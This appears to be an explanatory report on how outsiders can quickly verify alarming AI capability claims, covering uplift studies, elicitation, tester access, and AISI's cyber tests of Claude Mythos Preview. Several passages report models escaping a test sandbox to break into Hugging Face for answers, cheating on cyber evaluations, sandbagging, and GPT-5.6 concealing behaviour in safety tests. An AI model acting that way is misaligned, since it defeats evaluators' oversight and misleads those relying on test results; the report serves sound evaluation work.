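# Rapid independent verification of alarming AI capability claims during a crisis

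## What is an alarming capability claim, and what does it take to verify one?

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI model can do a specified thing, or help a person do it. The claim is alarming when that thing is, for example, breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Such claims come from the models' developers and from outside researchers, officials and journalists. A government that hears one may have days to decide whether to restrict the model, warn banks and hospitals, or do nothing, and it will not want to rely on the claimant's word. Independent verification is a check by people who neither made the claim nor gain from its outcome, using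 evidence they can examine themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and nonprofit evaluators such as METR do this work.

A checker can mistakenly accept a dangerous-capability claim that is false (a false alarm) or reject one that is true (a missed alarm). The two errors are seldom equally harmful, so a checker who is short of time has to know which one a given shortcut makes more likely.

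### Four kinds of claim

"This model is dangerous" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | A recorded run in which the model completes the task, and which other testers can repeat | Repeated failure in the hands of skilled testers with good tools and an ample computing budget |
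| The model gives people uplift | A controlled comparison in which people with the model do better than similar people without it | A comparison large enough to detect a meaningful gain, and no gain |
| Someone has misused the model | Logs, account records and traces on the victim's systems that tie the model to the act | Records complete enough to show another cause |
| The model as sold is dangerous | Harmful help that testers obtain from the public version, through its safeguards | Skilled and sustained attempts to get past the safeguards, all of which fail |

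Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the best other resources they could use. A model can be very good at a task and still provide little uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had 527 non-experts draw up mock chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Some used a pre-release model and some used only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every field they rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry. A headline based on those ratings alone would have been alarming about all four fields, but the plans improved by the margin the team had set beforehand only in the radiological field.

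Amazon's team then added safety training and filters aimed at the radiological result, tested again, and found that the model no longer crossed the thresholds. The claim that the model gives uplift was therefore true only of the earlier version. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access limits meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Users can find ways of asking that get past them, so testers often want a safeguards-off variant, a version without refusals or filters, to measure the underlying capability. That variant's score is still not a guaranteed upper limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also does some damage to the model. The paper recommends testing both versions.

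Investigators need logs, not benchmarks, to establish whether somebody has already misused a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. The models had acted on their own, without misuse by a customer, but an investigator of misuse would need the same sort of record. Even proof of misuse would not establish uplift, because a criminal may have asked a chatbot for something that a search engine would have supplied.

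Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview was mainly a claim about what the model could do. The company gave it to selected partners and had no plans to release it generally, so checking the claim could reveal little about any product the public could buy.

### Making a vague claim testable

Take the sentence "this model can help make a bioweapon." Nobody can confirm or refute it as it stands, because almost any correct answer about biology might count as help. With the Amazon team's design as a pattern, a checker could turn it into something like this:

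> People who have passed a college biology course but have no biology degree write better attack plans using version V of model M with its safeguards off than similar people do with only a search engine. Experts who don't know how each plan was written score the model-assisted plans at least a tenth of the scale higher, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The rewritten sentence specifies a user, a task, a comparison, a model version, the state of the safeguards and a measure of success. Changing any of these may change the answer.

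"Novice," for example, has no fixed meaning. For their biology plans, Gupta and colleagues wanted people who had taken at least one relevant college course. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy, who did the written tasks, and 47 with a technical background and some programming experience, who did the coding. Musheno argues that users start with different levels of experience and resources. A well-equipped laboratory may benefit from advice that would not help a beginner.

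The choice of task matters at least as much. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a 153-person laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect on whether participants completed the several stages of the work. Both results bear on whether a model can "help make a bioweapon," so quoting only one would be misleading. The Amazon sentence, too, concerns plans that nobody carried out, so the experts' estimates of success are informed guesses.

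A comparison with web search will overstate what a new model adds if people can already download another model that is nearly as good. The model version needs to be named because developers keep training their models. In May 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. The checker should also fix the measure of success before seeing any data. Gupta and colleagues required a gain that was statistically significant and worth at least 10% of the scale, both for plans people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans they revised with it.

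Even the word "uplift" needs defining. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the ways organizations use it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, mean any improvement in human performance from access to AI. AISI ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

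### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

A model that completes a task once, under honest conditions, can do the task, but a failure means either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration."

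The effect can be large. AISI found that models solved around 8% of the exercises in its suite of narrow cyber tasks only when it allowed them 10 million tokens or more per task (tokens are fragments of text, and testers measure computing budgets in them), so a tester who stopped earlier would have recorded those exercises as failures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, describes a more extreme case in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Meta had concluded from its cyber tests that a model had no dangerous ability. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score went from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but the same reasoning could as easily have missed a model that was. The number of attempts counted can also change the result. Google DeepMind's score on its one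 test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed for several attempts instead of one.

Careful testers report a success as evidence of a minimum capability and don't treat a failure as proof of inability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded from a success that the model was "at least" able to attack small, weakly defended networks. It did not conclude from a failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in an ordinary office-style part of the exercise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that nobody can yet rule out a given harmful capability with current tests.

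The asymmetry has two limits. First, a success can be spurious. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, and a high score from stolen answers would have been evidence of a different skill from the one being tested. Second, a genuine success shows that a model can do the task, but not that the skill is dangerous. Musheno's criterion is that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, and many impressive skills don't do that.

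Failing a test can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability, if the test is easy enough. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test that is much easier than the laboratory work it stands in for, and on which novices score 60%. A model that scored below 60% would be very unlikely to have expert-level laboratory skill, but a score above 60% would be only slight evidence that it did. Such tests are worth running first when time is short, since a clear failure may settle the question early.

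Strong models now pass most of the easy tests, though, so in many cases a checker can neither confirm a danger nor rule it out. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. The company had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it said that clearly ruling out the risk was "not possible," as Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

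### The steps of a check

1. Sort the claim. Decide which of the four kinds it is, and rewrite it in testable form. Nobody needs access to the model for this, so it can begin at once.
2. Secure access to the right thing. For a question about underlying ability that means the exact model version, preferably with safeguards off. For a question about the product it means the version on sale, and for alleged misuse it means the logs.
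3. Test, and record the elicitation along with the scores.
4. Judge the results against thresholds that the checkers wrote down beforehand. "Not settled" has to be one of the available verdicts.
5. Report. Developers will want to black out sensitive passages, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they have only narrow rights to do so, while the evaluators keep editorial control and explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions.
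6. Revise when a new version, better elicitation or fresh evidence turns up.

AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's April 7 announcement, but it had begun testing earlier, with tests that had taken years to build. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the results in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), dated April 14. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had early access to the model and had been running the same cyber tests since 2023. A team that starts without access or existing tests should not expect to publish results within a week.

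### What developers' own reports leave out

In the first hours of a scare, the most complete evidence available is often the developer's own report on the model, known as a model card or system card, but outsiders mostly cannot check the claim from it. Stein-Perlman read the 2025 reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of them strong, indicated safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. The company wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that they could not already do so.

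More recent reports have drawn similar complaints in other areas of risk. METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company rested its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion" across the field, in which researchers often release the materials behind routine benchmark scores, while developers who announce that a model gives no uplift above the danger threshold almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

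STREAM, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test is built and graded, how the model's capabilities are elicited, how the model performs, the human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. Under STREAM, a developer should state which model version it tested, which safeguards were active, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, whether it set those scores in advance, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

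In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three failed to meet the same seven of the 23 applicable criteria, including full details of elicitation and the conditions that would falsify the conclusion. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers may withhold elicitation details because these could help attackers or have commercial value, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed.

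Some of the omissions considerably affected how the results could be interpreted. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored them on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. OpenAI had reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test, so there appeared to be no progress. On the harder answer format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

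McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade reporting alone, so a good score doesn't show what the model can do. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as the report gave outsiders enough detail to see the flaw.

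## What access do outside testers need, and how fast can they get it?

Outsiders have to run their own tests to check a developer's results, and the developer usually controls most of what those tests require. Each missing item tends to cause a particular kind of error in the results.

### What testers need before they can start

Testers need the exact model version the claim concerns. A developer may be running many versions at once, including training checkpoints, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that even a single checkpoint can behave differently once the company adds a tool or relaxes a filter. A tester with the wrong version may raise a false alarm about a fault the company has already fixed, or clear a model that nobody uses. OpenAI says it gave outside testers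 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

Testers who can't use a version of the model without safeguards may mistake a refusal for an inability and miss a real danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that groups testing for cyber and biological risks used the company's models both with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning sometimes shows that the model had the answer but withheld it.

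Testers with too small a computing budget also err mostly by missing dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent). After a hundred straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%. This difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, testers often share a single connection with a query cap, which they soon reach.

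The developer's staff know which prompts, tools and settings get the most out of the model, so a tester without their advice may underestimate it. Their advice also matters when a tester tries to repeat a result. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that this can take a near-identical model and full documentation, down to exact prompts and scoring rules, which is often hard to obtain. Models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording, so if the second tester gets a different score, the original claim may be wrong or the prompts may just have been worded differently.

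Without logs, someone checking an allegation of misuse may blame the model for something a criminal did by other means, or clear the model because they found no trace of its use.

Testers without a secure place to work are unlikely to get the deeper kinds of access. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that the developer cannot watch, because a company that sees the questions can train its model to do well on them. By January 2026, Anthropic and AISI had tried one such system, which protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use.

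Testers also need legal permission to publish, or the public may hear only what suits the developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

When a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, they may have had a few days of queries or months in its offices. Two scales from January 2026 help to tell such arrangements apart. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify what the testers receive:

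- **AL1, or black-box access.** Testers send the model prompts and read its output, including the chain of thought. They can use safeguards-off variants and get basic information about the model.
- **AL2, or grey-box access.** Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token.
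- **AL3, or white-box access.** Testers can also inspect all of the model's internal computation and read the developer's full internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues believe that these access levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code does not spell out what "appropriate" means in practice, but it does specify at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues assume that much time even for AL1.

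Brundage and colleagues grade how far other people can rely on the conclusion. They call their grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions, with filters on or off | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
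| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; a developer's selective use of favorable results | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full model internals and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
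| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. When they wrote, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by about mid-2026. They did not think the top two levels were feasible yet.

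A check that has to finish in days doesn't fully meet the lowest level of either scale, but it can still apply AL1's model access and AAL-1's methods to one narrow claim if the developer cooperates. The testers would query the right version with its safeguards off, read the chain of thought and run existing tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors more often repeat selected results than whole test suites, choosing those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. In an emergency, the obvious results to repeat are those behind the alarming claim. Reproducing those results would be informative even after two days, but the testers should report a failure together with the time and access they had.

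Deeper access would probably add little in so short a time, because testers need time to use it. Log-probabilities may be an exception, because they sometimes let a tester read off how likely the model is to give a certain answer instead of estimating it from many repeated queries. Testers can then learn more from a limited number of queries. Charnock and colleagues seem undecided about documents, since testers in a hurry won't be able to read many, but good background information can partly make up for a short testing window. A short briefing from the developer's own test team would probably be more useful than its full archive.

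### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers have security reasons for limiting access, as well as commercial ones. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set these out in an Access–Risk Matrix. They work with RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, and consulted 39 experts. Each row of the matrix is a type of access and each column is something that could go wrong. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

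| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Seeing test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High | Not rated |
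| Using the computers it runs on | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Letting testers change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, carries the most risk overall. Querying is among the least risky kinds of access, but someone who sends enough well-chosen prompts can use the answers to train an imitation. A model can also leak, as happened in 2023 when Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers without adequate controls and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

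The ratings are expert judgments rather than counts of incidents, and Google supported the project. The case for deeper access also rests partly on extrapolation. Researchers with white-box access have found harmful behavior that querying missed, but they did so in models whose internals were already open. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

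This trade-off is less severe than it looks for an emergency check. When testers have only a few days, the most useful access is being able to query a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, which does not expose the model's internals. The main danger is that an attacker could get access to that version, which would help them as readily as it would help a tester.

### Public, unreleased and open-weight models

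Anyone can start testing a public model within hours, without asking permission. This works for checking a claim about the product as sold, because testers face the same safeguards a criminal would. Public access is a poor way to check a claim about underlying capability, because the safeguards can hide what the model can do, and Charnock and colleagues warn that caps on queries may leave too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

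Outside testers can examine an unreleased model, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only if its developer agrees or a government has the legal power to require access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators who depend on voluntary access "have to stay on their good side." Voluntary access can still be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The assessment window was four weeks, and METR had agreed the exercise with the companies beforehand.

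Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Testers therefore get white-box access at once, limited only by their own hardware, and other teams can repeat the work on an identical copy. But users can remove the safeguards, so testers have to work out what a determined attacker could make the model do with further training. Few outsiders can do that quickly. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company judged that outside groups mostly lacked the infrastructure to do the same, so it asked them to review its methods and results. That review alone took several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure.

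### How short windows weaken results

Testers often get far less than the Code's 20 business days. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can usually find only obvious problems with tools they already have. They lack the time to build new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed for technical reasons. The main risk is that testers miss real problems, but false alarms also become more likely because nobody has time to check whether a startling result recurs.

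In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days for testing, when they had once had weeks. Good tests were also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, undisclosed software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

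This evidence is mostly testimony and reasoning, and some of it comes from people who would benefit from longer contracts. Neither Axios nor Charnock and colleagues compare what testers found in the same model after one week and after four, so it is unclear how much testers miss in the shorter time. A long window also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release something quite different from what the testers studied.

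### When a model recognizes the test

A model may notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as a scenario that is too tidy or a task that resembles a well-known exercise, and behave differently than it would in real use. A clean record on a test of conduct, such as whether the model deceives its users, may therefore show only that it behaves well when it detects a test. In a capability test, a model may deliberately do worse than it can, which is called sandbagging. That possibility makes a failed test even weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

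Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. In *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, Callahan (2026) writes that Apollo, METR and AISI all found evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reasoned about its safety tests and concealed its behavior in them. His article, on a trade news site, is a second-hand account. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn when they are being evaluated, which leaves testers unsure how they would act elsewhere.

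In a short check, the most practical safeguard against sandbagging is access to the model's chain of thought. OpenAI gave some of its testers direct access to it because sandbagging may be visible nowhere else. Testers with only a few days could start with the runs that failed. If the chain of thought in those runs includes remarks that the model is probably being tested, the sensible verdict is "not settled." Finding no such remarks is only mildly reassuring, since the chain of thought may leave out things that influence the answer. Testers with white-box access can also look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, but an emergency team is unlikely to have that access.

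### What can be arranged beforehand

Negotiating terms, vetting staff and setting up secure computers take time, but most of that work is the same whichever claim later needs checking. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers assess evaluators' security before granting access, screen the people involved and issue credentials that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a named contact at the company. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. In a crisis, that delay could last until after the decision has been made, so a standing contract should also settle how soon testers may publish.

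Developers began embedding outside testers in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work on company premises with company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors and described a secure on-site environment and a procedure for disputes. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

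Critics said OpenAI's program gave outside assessors much less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

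In an emergency, what the testers are already studying may matter more than the messages. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior, and Apollo is studying whether models subvert human control. If the next alarm were about biological weapons, either team would already have secure access to the building, but it would need a new agreement and different experts. Brundage and colleagues propose that certain events, such as a new release or a serious incident, should trigger a review. To reduce the delay, a contract could add a credible public claim of dangerous capability to those triggers and name the specialists to call.

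Testers can also keep results from older models ready for comparison. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 for deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026, it compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. In an emergency, testers can use such a baseline to quickly put an alarming score in context. If a model that has been on sale for a year scores as high on the same test, the new one has probably not created a new danger, although the test may be too easy to tell them apart.

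## How can a claim about cyberattacks be checked in days?

Testers can check a claim about hacking faster than most other alarming claims, because the target can be a simulated computer and a program can score the result. They can sometimes get past a public product's safeguards within a working day. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT. Finding out what an unreleased model can do by itself is harder, as Claude Mythos Preview shows.

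### What Anthropic claimed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the company's evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

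Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two claims that the announcement combined. One is that the model is much better at finding flaws, and the other is that it is much better at writing exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a flaw into a break-in. An attacker needs both skills. Carlini and colleagues reported that, given known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

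Many people were unconvinced. According to Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. Others recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described GPT-2 as too powerful for general release. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport saw solid incremental progress in the results of a public benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

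### When the testing began

AISI published its evaluation on April 13, six days after the announcement, but it had more than six days for testing because it had early access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, calls the work "pre-deployment testing." A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organizations with access to Mythos before its release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament.

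The system card that Anthropic issued with the announcement already included results from unnamed outside testers who had examined an "early snapshot" of the model. Those results closely match what AISI published six days later, although the card gives a human expert's time on the main exercise as over 10 hours and AISI gives it as 20. If the testers were AISI, most of the testing was finished before the public heard of the model.

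Neither AISI nor Anthropic has said when AISI's access began. Anthropic first let its own staff use an early version of the model on February 24. If AISI did not get access before Anthropic's staff did, it had at most seven weeks between access and publication.

AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model, according to The New York Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a later release to which AISI did not get early access.

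### Capture-the-flag tasks

The simplest of AISI's cyber exercises is the capture-the-flag task, which security professionals also use for training and competitions. It works like this:

1. The testers build a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it.
2. They connect the model to the system, give it ordinary hacking tools and tell it to find the flag.
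3. The model inspects the system, tries something, reads the response and tries again until it finds the flag or uses up its token budget.
4. A program compares the model's answer with the real flag.
5. The testers repeat the task several times and average the results.

AISI has such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at the expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

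A team with working access could get through a set like this in a few days, because a program scores the runs and many can happen at once. But somebody still has to check the transcripts for cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Published tasks are a poor choice for an emergency. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the public Cybench set, on each of ten tries, so that set can no longer show which of two strong models is better. Published solutions may also have been in a model's training data. Private tasks avoid this second problem, but they too can become too easy. By May, Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite every time, even on a small token budget.

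### Cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, but a real intruder has to string many steps together. A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers in which testers have built a complete attack path. They place the model at an entry point and give it a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. The model has to find the path unaided, using what it learns on one machine to reach the next. The testers record how many steps it completes, so a run that falls short of the goal is still informative.

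AISI's main range, "The Last Ones," imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the entire network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

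The model failed on the second range, "Cooling Tower," which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted at the time that the model had got stuck before reaching the industrial part.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. The model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The ranges have no active defenders and lack the usual defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms that would get a human intruder thrown out. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned new ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, partly because undefended ones would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

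### How little ten runs settle

Three successes in ten runs give an observed success rate of 30%, but the true rate could be very different. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare.

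That is precise enough for some decisions, such as whether a government should warn companies with weak networks. Even at 7%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of at least one complete takeover.

Ten runs are much less useful for comparing models. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs. If the two models were equally good and had three successes in twenty runs between them, all three would come from the same model about one time in five. The average number of steps is better evidence of a difference because it uses every run.

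AISI would have needed about 80 runs to estimate a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points either way. If each run used its whole budget, the runs would cost at least $200,000 at Anthropic's partner price of $25 per million input tokens, before any discounts. A government could afford that in an emergency, provided the developer lifted its usual caps on queries.

### What changed in May

A month later AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals in the table use the same method as above.

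| Model version | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Success rates compatible with that result | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7%–65% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7%–65% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26%–88% | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" matters more because no model had managed it before.

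The first version may have been less capable, or it may only have been unlucky in its ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since April 7, so AISI's first evaluation, published on April 13, described a version that was already out of date. A power plant operator reassured by the "Cooling Tower" failure would have been relying on a test of that outdated version. Before publishing a first negative result, a checker should ask the developer in writing whether a newer version exists.

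### Reproducing the flaws themselves

AISI could not use its ranges to test Anthropic's boldest claim, that its model could find unknown flaws in some of the most carefully examined software in the world. According to the system card, ranges of this kind contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Checking Anthropic's claim takes a different method, which is easier in some ways because an outsider can reproduce a software flaw.

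The checker needs the affected version of the program and the input that is supposed to trigger the flaw. They install the program on a clean, isolated machine that the claimant has never touched, run the input and see whether the program fails as described. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects these automatically. The checker then tries the same input on a repaired version. If that version crashes too, the input probably triggered a different fault. For a single well-documented flaw, this might take an engineer an afternoon.

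A crash shows that a flaw is real, but not that it is serious. For example, Anthropic showcased a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that Carlini and colleagues themselves thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. The people who maintain a program's code are usually the best judges of whether an attacker could reach a flaw in practice. When these maintainers issue a repair, they also give the public confirmation from someone other than the claimant. By April 7, the maintainers of FFmpeg, the Linux kernel and the OpenBSD operating system had all repaired the flaws that Anthropic named in its announcement.

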